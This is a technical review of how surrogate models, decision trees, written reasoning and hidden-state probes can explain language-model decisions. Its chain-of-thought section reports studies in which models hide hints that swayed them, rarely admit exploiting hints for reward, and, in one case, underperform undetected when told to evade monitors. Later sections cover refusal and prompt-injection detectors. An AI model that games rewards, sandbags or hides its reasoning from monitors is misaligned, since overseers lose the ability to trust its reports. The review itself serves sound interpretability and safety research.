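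Researchers can see the split only if they vary the inputs across the 40,000 threshold or compare the effect of debt in the two neighbourhoods. They should compare effects in log-odds, because even in an additive logistic model, a factor changes the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. LAMP does not allow this comparison across texts, because each text has its own factors.

### A test with a veto

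Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by adding an attribute that makes all the others irrelevant. In the drug problems, they could state that a drug is no longer manufactured, since a drug nobody can obtain won't help a patient, however effective it is. The prompt would still require a choice between A and B.

A veto tree would first ask which drugs are available. If only one is, it picks that drug. If both are, it compares the remaining attributes, here with the same weighted sum as before. If neither is, the other attributes cannot matter, so it picks at random. An additive model instead subtracts a fixed amount, say 6, from the total of any unavailable drug. Take-the-best checks availability and then efficacy. For the pair of drugs in the earlier example, the rules predict these chances of choosing A:

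| Unavailable drug | Additive model | Veto tree | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| A only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| B only | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 75% | 50% | 100% |

When only one drug is unavailable, all three rules give almost the same answer, so a dataset full of such cases would not distinguish them. The case with both drugs unavailable would, because the two penalties in the additive model cancel and the other attributes count as much as before. Researchers would have to record each drug's availability separately, because recording only the difference, as in Freedman and Toni's cells, would make "both available" and "both unavailable" look identical.

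With 100 different pairs that each have a predicted probability near 75%, the standard error would be under five percentage points, so a result near 50% would be easy to distinguish from 75%. But any distracting sentence might also produce that result by making a model answer more randomly. As a control, researchers could add an irrelevant note that both drugs come in blue boxes. If the rate stays near 75% with this note but falls to 50% when both drugs are unavailable, distraction is an unlikely explanation.

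A reversal would be harder to attribute to noise. Suppose drug A causes drowsiness and drug B does not. The prompt describes either a patient who cannot sleep or a lorry driver who takes the drug before work. A sensible model should prefer A for the first patient and B for the second. If the researchers also swap the drugs' positions for each patient, the four choices form a pattern that no additive score can reproduce, the same pattern as in the lending rule that reversed the effect of debt for business owners.

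Many language models would probably pass this test, since they can follow instructions about what a user wants. An additive formula can therefore describe choices well within a fixed context, as it did for Freedman and Toni, but fail across contexts. However, a formula that multiplies drowsiness by +1 for the insomniac and −1 for the driver would fit the reversal as well as a tree with the patient at its root, even though the formula has no order of questions. Researchers would have to intervene on a model's hidden states to find out whether it uses information about the patient first.

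## Comparing trees with written reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is the main reason to think that they reason in sequence. If a model writes about income and then about debt, a tree that tests income and then debt seems to describe its steps. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent preprints that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. But a chain of thought can be used to judge a tree only if it is faithful itself.

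The trees compared here classify inputs. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) instead uses "tree" to mean a diagram of a single reasoning text that shows where the model explores or returns to an idea.

### Models trained to imitate a known tree

Written reasoning is easier to judge when researchers have chosen the right tree themselves. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, trained five open language models to imitate three simple classifiers. One was a random tree of depth 7 that splits on two numbers, another was a logistic regression with eight features, and the third was a tree they designed for a fictional mortgage review. They applied the mortgage tree to real applications from 2022 and turned each split into a sentence, such as "The income is lower than $110000."

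Cahlik and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples made from 2,000 inputs and tested them on 200 others. An answer gave only the verdict, while an explanation worked through every comparison and ended with a verdict. In one setting, the models first wrote a short reasoning sequence, such as "1,0,0,0,1", which recorded the result of each split and then the verdict. The model then received a command either to answer or to explain. It wrote the answer and the explanation separately, so neither could influence the other. The researchers counted how often the two verdicts matched.

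These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it learned to answer and explain together:

| Classifier | Reasoning sequence | Correct answers | Correct explanations | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-7 tree | No | 47.5% | 98.5% | 48.0% |
| Depth-7 tree | Yes | 74.5% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | No | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.0% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 89.0% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
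| Mortgage tree | No | 84.0% | 93.5% | 82.5% |
| Mortgage tree | Yes | 98.5% | 98.5% | 100% |

Without the reasoning sequence, Llama's explanations of the depth-7 tree reached the right verdict 98.5% of the time, but its direct answers were right only 47.5% of the time, no better than chance. If the two were unrelated, they would agree in 0.475 × 0.985 + 0.525 × 0.015 = 47.6% of cases, and they agreed in 48.0%. A researcher who compared the explanations with the target tree would have found an excellent match, although the explanations had nothing to do with how the model produced its answers.

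With the reasoning sequence, the explanations described the target tree less accurately but matched the model's answers much more closely. The other four models showed the same pattern on this tree, with 71.5% to 87.5% of answers correct and at least 99.5% agreement between answers and explanations.

A known tree also lets researchers check the written path one split at a time. Llama's reasoning sequences got the first split right for 99.5% of inputs, the fifth for 89.5% and the seventh for 74.5%. Its explanations matched the reasoning sequences at every split, including the mistakes. The written path therefore became less accurate further down the tree, which researchers could not see from a single score for the verdicts.

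To test whether the model used the sequence, Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped entries in it. They report that almost all the changes carried over into the answers and explanations, but give no figures. Because they flipped the final verdict as well as the splits, the model may have copied its answer from the last entry. A stronger test would flip one early split, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model follows the tree, it should take the other branch.

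### What a matching path leaves open

The logistic regression has no order of evaluation, but the models learned to explain it step by step too, adding one weighted number at a time to a running total. Step-by-step text therefore favours a tree over an additive model only if earlier results determine which questions come next, for example if the model stops discussing an application once it finds that the income is low.

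A model can also write its steps in a different order from the one in which it computes them. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), a six-layer transformer learned to write the path from a tree's root to a chosen leaf with 99.9% accuracy. For short paths, it worked backwards from the leaf in its hidden states and computed the whole path before writing the root, so someone who read only the output would infer the wrong order of computation.

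Cahlik and colleagues' models wrote out decision paths because their training examples contained them, so the experiment cannot show that an ordinary language model decides by following a tree. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to testing reports that models weren't trained to give, though the decision rule it used was a weighted sum, not a tree. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using particular attribute weights, then asked each model how much weight it gave each attribute.

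The reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from GPT-4o's choices, and at 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models reported weights for the same decisions, the correlations with the fine-tuned models' weights were only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models therefore weren't just guessing which attributes anyone would find important. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Freedman and Toni also found only a partial match between the attributes that models named and those inferred from their choices.

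### Influences that the text leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically changed the models' answers but were never mentioned in the models' reasoning.

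Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

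Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as influential, although a model might occasionally switch for another reason. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other language models.

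| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

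The table omits the sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place without adding any text. The largest gap is for the professor hint. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model writes "the professor prefers C, but let me work it out" and then chooses C, the keyword search would count it but Claude might not.

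Estimates for the same model also vary between studies. Young measured an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier 39%, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different criteria for acknowledgment. Rates also depend on whether researchers read the reasoning or the final answer. In a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

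Omissions like these can make a correct tree differ from the model's written reasoning. Suppose some loan applications include a note that the branch manager favours the applicant, and the note changes the model's verdict. A tree fitted to the verdicts could include a split on the note, while the model writes only about income and debt. Removing the note and checking whether the verdict changes would show which account is right.

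*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model which omits a hint may have given an incomplete explanation rather than an unfaithful one, since the steps it wrote may be real even if something else also influenced them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hidden influence could bias the many small choices a model makes as it writes while leaving each sentence plausible. For example, the manager's note might lead the model to call a borderline debt "manageable". The written path would then be "income is high, debt is manageable, approve", and a tree that matched it would also leave out the note.

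A model may reach its answer before it writes most of its reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. A tree that matches text written after the decision may describe only a justification, not how the model decided. However, a stable answer doesn't prove that the text had no effect, since the reasoning might have confirmed an early guess that it could have overturned.

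The newest evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, quoted in the essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra includes less of this information and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

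OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text. Monitorability is also narrower than faithfulness, because a monitor needs only enough information to catch particular misbehaviour. The decline in monitorability doesn't show how often Astra omits a factor when it assesses a loan, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models write more faithful accounts.

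### Tasks that require written reasoning

The main reply to this evidence is that a model must write down part of its reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing. Information only moves forward through the layers, so a model can build further on a result from a late layer only by writing a token and reading it back.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without an intermediate step that people can read. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the paper calculates an upper limit of 11,662 consecutive simple operations, such as adding two numbers. The limit barely grows with the length of the text, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens.

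*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on a problem of this kind. The model receives a list of rotations, drawn from the 60 that leave an icosahedron looking the same, and has to find their combined effect. Models trained to write the running result solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 rotations. Replacing that text with filler before the model answered cut accuracy to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 options.

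Larger open models also depended on their written reasoning in mathematics. Replacing it with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer. Sentence order therefore matters little once the text is complete, though it may matter while the model is working out the answer. He and colleagues also note that their proofs do not require the text to be faithful or readable.

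In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether people can follow the text that a model needs to reach its answer. It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten previous attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. A model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

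Among 21,272 responses in which the model needed to write to use the clue, METR found only three where it plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. When the clues were easy, models often did not mention using them. These results support the reply, but METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues. It also manually checked only the responses that another language model had flagged as unfaithful, so it could have missed others. The models it tested were older than Astra.

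The reply is weaker for decision trees, because following a tree doesn't require long serial computation. A model could in principle follow even the depth-7 tree without writing anything, using a construction like Lee and Jaakkola's that evaluates all splits at once. Cahlik and colleagues' models failed to do so, but they may not have learned the parallel solution from 2,000 examples. In He and colleagues' experiments, a transformer similarly did not learn to solve an easier version of their problem without writing, although it could have in principle.

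Changes in architecture could also weaken the reply. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which reuse layers to do more computation before writing a token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The experts in Fortune's report worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

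### When agreement counts as evidence

If a tree and a model's written reasoning both put income before debt, the reason may be that the application form lists income first. Researchers can reverse the order of the items on the form and see whether the model then writes about debt first. They can also replace the reasoning with filler. If the verdicts stay the same, the model can reach them without the reasoning, and agreement between the reasoning and a tree is weak evidence of how the model decides.

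If the verdicts do change, researchers can check whether the written steps depend on one another in the way the model presents them. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure that amounts to

unfaithful share = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is how much information the model takes from the earlier steps that logically support each new step, and D₁ is how much additional information it takes from the rest of the text. Suppose the model remarks that the applicant's letter is polite, then writes "income is high", "debt is low" and "approve". Income and debt are enough to support "approve", so if hiding the remark makes "approve" less likely, the remark adds to D₁. Liu and colleagues found only a weak or inconsistent link between this measure and correct answers, so accuracy can't be used in its place. The measure would not detect the influence of the manager's note,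 because the note is in the prompt and the measure covers only dependence on the model's own text.

Researchers can then edit a step and let the model continue. For an applicant with high income and high debt, they could change "income is high" to "income is low". The income-first tree predicts that the model will reject the applicant without considering debt. If the model discusses debt before rejecting the applicant, its written steps do not follow that tree, even though the verdict matches the prediction.

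Agreement between a tree and the model's written reasoning is good evidence for the tree if the model relies on the text to decide, if editing the text changes the model's later steps as the tree predicts, and if changing the application confirms that the text omits no important influence. This evidence supports the tree as an account of the steps the model writes down. The model may still perform thousands of operations before each token, and only tests of its hidden states during reasoning could reveal their order.

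## Surrogates built from hidden states

Researchers can download an open model's weights and record the hidden states it computes while reaching a verdict. They can then build a surrogate from those states instead of fitting one to the model's answers. Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) call this a structured surrogate in *Latent Debate*.

A conventional surrogate S only has to match the output of the model M, so that S(x) ≈ M(x) for each input x. Chen and colleagues instead write the model as M(x) = (h(x), y(x)), where y is the answer and h is the internal structure that leads to it. A structured surrogate has to approximate both:

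ĥ(x) ≈ h(x) and ŷ(x) ≈ y(x)

The two loan trees from earlier have the same ŷ but different ĥ. If a model processed income first, at most one of them could be a good structured surrogate for it.

### Hidden states as arguments

Chen and colleagues gave language models claims such as "Spiders can use surface tension to walk on water", followed by "The statement is True or False:". They took the hidden states of the last five or six tokens at every layer except the final one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so six tokens give 6 × 31 = 186 hidden states.

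Chen and colleagues then read each hidden state as if the model had to answer at that point. This technique, the logit lens, compares earlier hidden states with the model's vocabulary, as the model normally does only with the final one. They use just two words, True and False, and rescale the result to run from −1 (False) to 1 (True). They then multiply it by a weight for the token to get the initial strength, τ. The weight measures how much deleting the token changes the meaning of the text. Deleting "not" from "Tokyo is not in Japan" changes the meaning a lot, so "not" has a high weight.

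Each hidden state now counts as an "argument" for True or False, a word that Chen and colleagues use metaphorically. Within a layer, each token's argument feeds into the argument of the next token to the right. The rightmost argument also feeds into the rightmost argument of the layer above, and the one at the top right gives the verdict. One argument "supports" another if their signs match and "attacks" it if they differ. The final strength, σ, is

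σ = tanh(E) + τ(1 − tanh|E|)

where E is the sum of the final strengths of the arguments that feed into this one, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If E is near zero, an argument keeps its own initial strength. As E grows in either direction, the incoming arguments matter more.

For example, suppose there are only two tokens and two layers:

| Argument | τ | E | σ |
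|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, left token | −0.6 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Layer 1, right token | 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.44 |
| Layer 2, left token | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2, right token | 0.2 | −0.34 | −0.20 |

The verdict is False, although the top-right hidden state alone reads as True, because the strong reading of the first token in the first layer outweighs the other three.

This is an argument graph, not a decision tree. In a tree, each answer determines the next question, but here all 186 arguments can affect every verdict. The formula adds the signed strengths of supporters and attackers, and Chen and colleagues prove that increasing E never lowers σ. So no argument can reverse the effect of another, whereas employment reversed the effect of debt in the lending rule for business owners. In this respect the graph is closer to an additive model than to a tree.

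No published study appears to have built a decision tree from a language model's hidden states and tested it as an account of how the model decides. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing whether a readable sequence of steps can describe a language model's decision. They propose a definite order of steps, tie each step to a particular hidden state, and compare their graph with other ways of combining the same states.

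### How well the debate matches the model

Chen and colleagues tested three models on six datasets of 500 claims each. The table gives the average share of claims on which each method agreed with the model.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument chosen at random | 70.5% | 70.8% | 67.8% |
| Average of all arguments | 80.0% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
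| Debate without token weights | 80.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Full debate | 83.6% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Top-right argument alone | 87.0% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

The full debate did better than simple averaging on all three models, but its lead over a majority vote on Mistral-7B was five claims out of 3,000. On the first two models, the debate without token weights did no better than averaging, so the gain there depends on the weights. These weights come from a separate model for comparing sentences, not from the computation that the surrogate is supposed to describe. Comparing the debate with a weighted average would have shown whether the graph adds anything once the weights are included.

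Some of the agreement may also arise because the model gives some verdicts more often than others, which inflates fidelity. On one dataset, five methods each agreed with Llama-3.1-8B on exactly 77.0% of claims, as they would if they all gave the same verdict for every claim.

The last row shows that, on two of the three models, a single hidden state from the next-to-last layer predicted the answer better than the whole graph did. Chen and colleagues reply that a single state is not structurally faithful, since it leaves out the model's internal organisation. But their comparisons measure only agreement on answers, which is the ŷ half of their definition, and do not show that ĥ is close to h.

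There is also a reason to doubt that it is. In a transformer, a token's hidden state depends on the states of that token and earlier tokens in the layer below. The graph instead passes strength between tokens in the same layer, and connects layers only through the last token.

Chen and colleagues also tried graphs with more connections. In this comparison, the original graph agreed with the model on 84.3% of claims. Agreement fell to 58.6% when they connected each argument to its right-hand neighbour and to the same token one layer up. It was 47.8% in the densest graph, where each argument feeds into all later arguments in its layer and into the same token in all higher layers.

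They take this as support for the simple graph, but the formula may be partly responsible. With six tokens and 31 layers, the top-right argument in the densest graph has 35 others feeding into it. If each has a strength of 0.1, E is 3.5 and the argument's own reading keeps 0.2% of its weight. The denser graph thus gives almost no weight to the hidden state that best predicts the answer. The result shows that this formula works badly on dense graphs, but it doesn't show that the model itself combines information through a sparse graph.

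Higher agreement could also make the surrogate less informative. The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer, trained to make that layer's predictions resemble the final layer's. Using it raised average agreement on three datasets from 86.6% to 93.2%, but made the debate worse at detecting hallucinations (factually wrong answers). Chen and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer higher than a random correct one. AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5.

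Chen and colleagues suggest that training the middle layers' readings to match the final layer may distort information about factual accuracy. A surrogate built on those readings will match the final answer more often, but it may reveal less about whether the middle layers differed from that answer.

They concede in their limitations section that their faithfulness results are not significantly better than those of simpler methods, such as probing each layer or reading a single state. By "faithfulness" they mean agreement with the model's answers, so this concession is about fidelity.

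### Tree ensembles as detectors

Chen and colleagues used decision trees for their hallucination detector. They divided the layers into lower, middle and upper regions and computed five features for each: the mean and variance of the initial strengths, the mean and variance of the final strengths, and the number of attacks. They then used XGBoost, which fits small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds their outputs. The detector has 100 trees with a maximum depth of 2.

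The tree-based detector's average AUROC was 0.82, the same as that of a small neural network that reads the final layer's hidden state directly. When both detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on the other five, the trees scored 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the network.

The most important feature was the variance of the initial strengths in the middle layers. Used alone, the variance of initial strengths had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the variance of final strengths and 0.58 for the number of attacks. Initial strengths are set before the arguments affect one another, so much of the detector's performance comes from the readings of the hidden states rather than from the debate.

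In *AlignTree*, Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) use a random forest to block harmful prompts. One group of features measures how far the last token's hidden state points in a "refusal direction". To find this direction, they subtract the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They do this at many positions and layers, and keep the direction that most affects refusals when added to or removed from the model's hidden states.

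The other features come from support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries between harmful and harmless prompts. Goren and colleagues train one for each of eight token positions at every layer. For a model with 32 layers, they train 256 and keep the 16 most accurate. Adding the 32 refusal scores, one per layer, gives the forest 48 features. It has 50 trees of depth 6 or less, and its training labels come from datasets of harmful and harmless prompts.

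On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 91% of prompts requesting malicious code succeeded without a defence and 4% succeeded with AlignTree. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to identify most of these prompts, but the model complied with them. If AlignTree's forest described the model's own decision rule, it would have predicted compliance.

A detector can work well without describing how the model decides. The XGBoost detector learns to identify wrong answers, and AlignTree learns to identify prompts that people have labelled harmful. Neither learns to predict what the model will do. Similarly, if a loan officer taps her pen when she is unsure, a colleague could use the tapping to predict which of her loans will go bad, even though it plays no part in her decisions.

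The same gap appears when models review code. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), probes on five models identified insecure code with 72% to 77% accuracy. When asked directly, the models gave the right yes/no answer 49% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

Researchers could instead train a forest to predict the model's own refusals, which would make the forest a surrogate. They would still need to intervene on the hidden states to show that the model uses the same features or splits.

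### Probes that learn the task themselves

Any classifier trained on hidden states, including a decision tree, is a probe, and a strong enough probe can learn a task that the model never performed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

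Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, reduced to 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe can also learn nearly arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what the hidden states represent.

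Decision trees have the same problem, because they can choose among thousands of numbers at every split. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers. Suppose a node holds ten loan applicants, five of them randomly labeled "approve". A number unrelated to the labels has a 2 in 252 chance of separating the two groups perfectly with a single threshold. If all 4,096 numbers were independent, about 33 of them would do so by chance, and any of these could produce a split that looks convincing.

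Testing the tree on new applicants would expose splits of this kind, but not every form of memorisation. Suppose many of the letters mention the same few employers. Researchers could give each employer a random verdict and train the same kind of tree to predict it. If this tree succeeds on new letters that mention the same employers, it has learned to recognise employers and memorise their verdicts. The original tree could have learned the real verdicts in the same way. Researchers could also test the original tree only on employers absent from its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, similarly tested its probe on unseen words.

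Selectivity is an imperfect measure because performance on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Hidden states usually contain information about which word is present, which can help a probe predict random labels too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look less selective than the other probes, although other tests suggested the opposite.

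Control tasks can also miss a probe that works out the verdict instead of memorising it. Suppose a hidden state contains an applicant's employment and debt, but the model has not yet combined them. For the lender who wants low debt from salaried applicants and high debt from business owners, a tree could split on employment, then on debt, and get every verdict right, even though the tree, not the model, applied the rule. A random control would not reveal this, because the lender's rule is simple enough for the tree to fit and a random rule is not.

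*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives an example from models that forecast sequences of numbers. A small neural network used as a probe recovered quantities such as volatility no better from later layers than from the first, whereas a linear probe improved only after a later step. The first layer only applies a linear transformation to the input, so the small network was probably calculating volatility itself from nearly raw data.

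One safeguard is to give the probe hidden states from an untrained model. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) did this with a copy of Mistral-7B whose weights were all random. If a loan tree worked as well on the random copy, its success would not depend on anything the real model had learned.

### Linear and non-linear probes compared

Recent experiments suggest that flexible probes often gain little over simpler ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison here in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 yes/no tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and identifying spam. They trained five kinds of probe, including XGBoost and small neural networks, on hidden states from Gemma-2-9B. Logistic regression, an additive model, scored highest on more tasks than any other method.

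*MedProb* (2026) studies questions about medical images. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% for one model and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% for another. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests whether hidden states reveal that a model has read malicious instructions planted in its input. A linear probe did better than a small neural network on this task, with an AUROC of 0.948 to 0.972 across four layers, compared with 0.892 to 0.947.

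*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) examines ten combinations of task and model where the logit lens could not read the answer at any layer. A small neural network could read it in five of them. The network also appeared to succeed in six cases involving the colours of objects, where its ten best guesses included the right colour more than 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected those six results because a control task showed that the network was relying on how common each colour was.

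Goren and colleagues also found a large difference on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where 61% of the malicious-code prompts still succeeded with linear support vector machines, compared with 4% with non-linear ones. On Gemma-3-12B, the linear version did slightly better, with 8% of prompts succeeding compared with 10%. The value of non-linear features therefore varies between models.

A language model scores the words in its vocabulary with a linear function of its final hidden state. By that point, a linear probe has to be able to read the model's decision, whether the model reached it by adding up evidence or by following a tree. The success of linear probes therefore does not show that models decide additively.

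## Testing hidden states for ordered steps

A probe can show that a hidden state contains an answer. A decision tree also specifies when the model computes that answer and how it uses it. Researchers can test whether the tree is right about both by changing hidden states partway through a computation.

### What a tree predicts inside a model

If a language model follows the income-first tree, its hidden states should contain the answer to the income question, and changing that answer should change some verdicts. For low earners, the model should never compute whether the debt is low.

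The prediction about low earners separates a tree from a network that answers both questions at once. Let a = 1 if income is above 40,000, and 0 otherwise. A parallel network also sets b = 1 for every applicant who owes less than 10,000, and then combines the two answers:

verdict = ReLU(a + b − 1)

In the parallel network, the verdict is 1 (approve) only when a and b are both 1. In the sequential network, b is 1 only if a is 1 and the debt is below 10,000, and the verdict is b. The two networks give every applicant the same verdict, but for a low earner with low debt, b is 1 in the parallel network and 0 in the sequential one.

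A transformer runs all its layers for every applicant, so "not asking" about debt can only mean that the model never compares the debt with 10,000 or that no later step uses the result. It may be hard to tell which with a probe, because the debt figure is in the prompt and a flexible probe could make the comparison itself. Control tasks only partly address this risk.

### The interchange test

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing an account by intervening on it and on the network in the same way. If matching interventions have matching effects, the account is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers match a step in the account, such as the income question, to part of a hidden state. They run the network on two inputs, copy that part from one run into the other, and let the network finish. They check whether the output matches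 the account's prediction for the same swap.

Suppose a model rejects Ana, who has a low income and low debt, and Ben, who has a high income and high debt, but approves Cara, who has a high income and low debt. If researchers copy Ben's income answer into Ana's run, the income-first tree then checks Ana's debt, which is low, and approves her. The model should also approve her, even though it rejected both Ana and Ben. That result would be hard to explain unless the model combined the copied income answer with Ana's own debt.

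A parallel network would also produce this result, so researchers need a second swap. The income-first tree never reaches the debt question for Ana. Its verdict depends only on the last answer it obtains, so inserting Cara's answer, "debt is low", leads to approval. The same swap changes nothing in a parallel network, which has already computed that Ana's debt is low.

| Swap into Ana's run | Income-first tree | Debt-first tree | Parallel network |
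|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's income answer | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Cara's debt answer | Approve | Reject | Reject |

The debt-first tree predicts rejection for the first swap because it never reaches the income question for Ben, so there is no income answer to copy. But the model would also reject Ana if the researchers had copied the wrong part of the hidden state. To test the debt-first tree fairly, they should exchange the roles of income and debt, so that this tree predicts approvals.

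The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (number of swaps where the network's output matches the prediction) / (number of swaps)

Like fidelity, this score can be misleadingly high. Copying the income answer from each of the four kinds of applicant into each of the four gives 16 swaps. The income-first tree predicts a changed verdict in four of them, where the recipient has low debt and the other applicant has the opposite income. Even if the swaps had no effect on the network, the score would be 12/16, or 75%. Researchers should report results separately for the swaps where the tree predicts a change.

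In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to say whether a price lay between a lower and an upper limit. They found that an account with two yes/no variables, one for each limit, described the model's computation well. Like the loan rule, this account requires a favourable answer to both questions. But it does not order the questions, so it is closer to the parallel network than to a tree.

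### Ordered steps in a small transformer

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) read hidden states and intervened on them, using a task with known steps. The model receives a list of numbers. The task is to multiply the first two, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50, then repeat this with the result and the next number. For 3, 4, 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16, the answer.

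The experiment used a three-layer transformer trained with CODI, a method for latent chain of thought, in which a model reasons through hidden states instead of words. During training, the model learns two modes. In one, it writes out every intermediate result. In the other, it passes through six "latent thoughts", hidden states that it feeds back into itself, and then gives only the answer.

In the three-number task, the logit lens could read the intermediate result at all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan tested whether the model used this result by pairing lists that ended in the same number but had different intermediate results. For example, 2, 7, 5 has an intermediate result of 15 and an answer of 26. Copying the hidden state from this list into the run for 3, 4, 5 should change the answer from 16 to 26.

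They also blocked the answer position from reading the thoughts and the markers around them, which cut accuracy to 3.8%. They then unblocked one position at a time.

| Position | Answer changed to that of the other list | Accuracy with only this position unblocked |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the thoughts | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
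| Thought 6 | about 0% | 28% |

Swaps at the opening marker had the largest effect, but that marker alone was almost useless at the answer position. This suggests that the intermediate result passes from the marker into the early thoughts and then to the answer, which is evidence of ordered steps.

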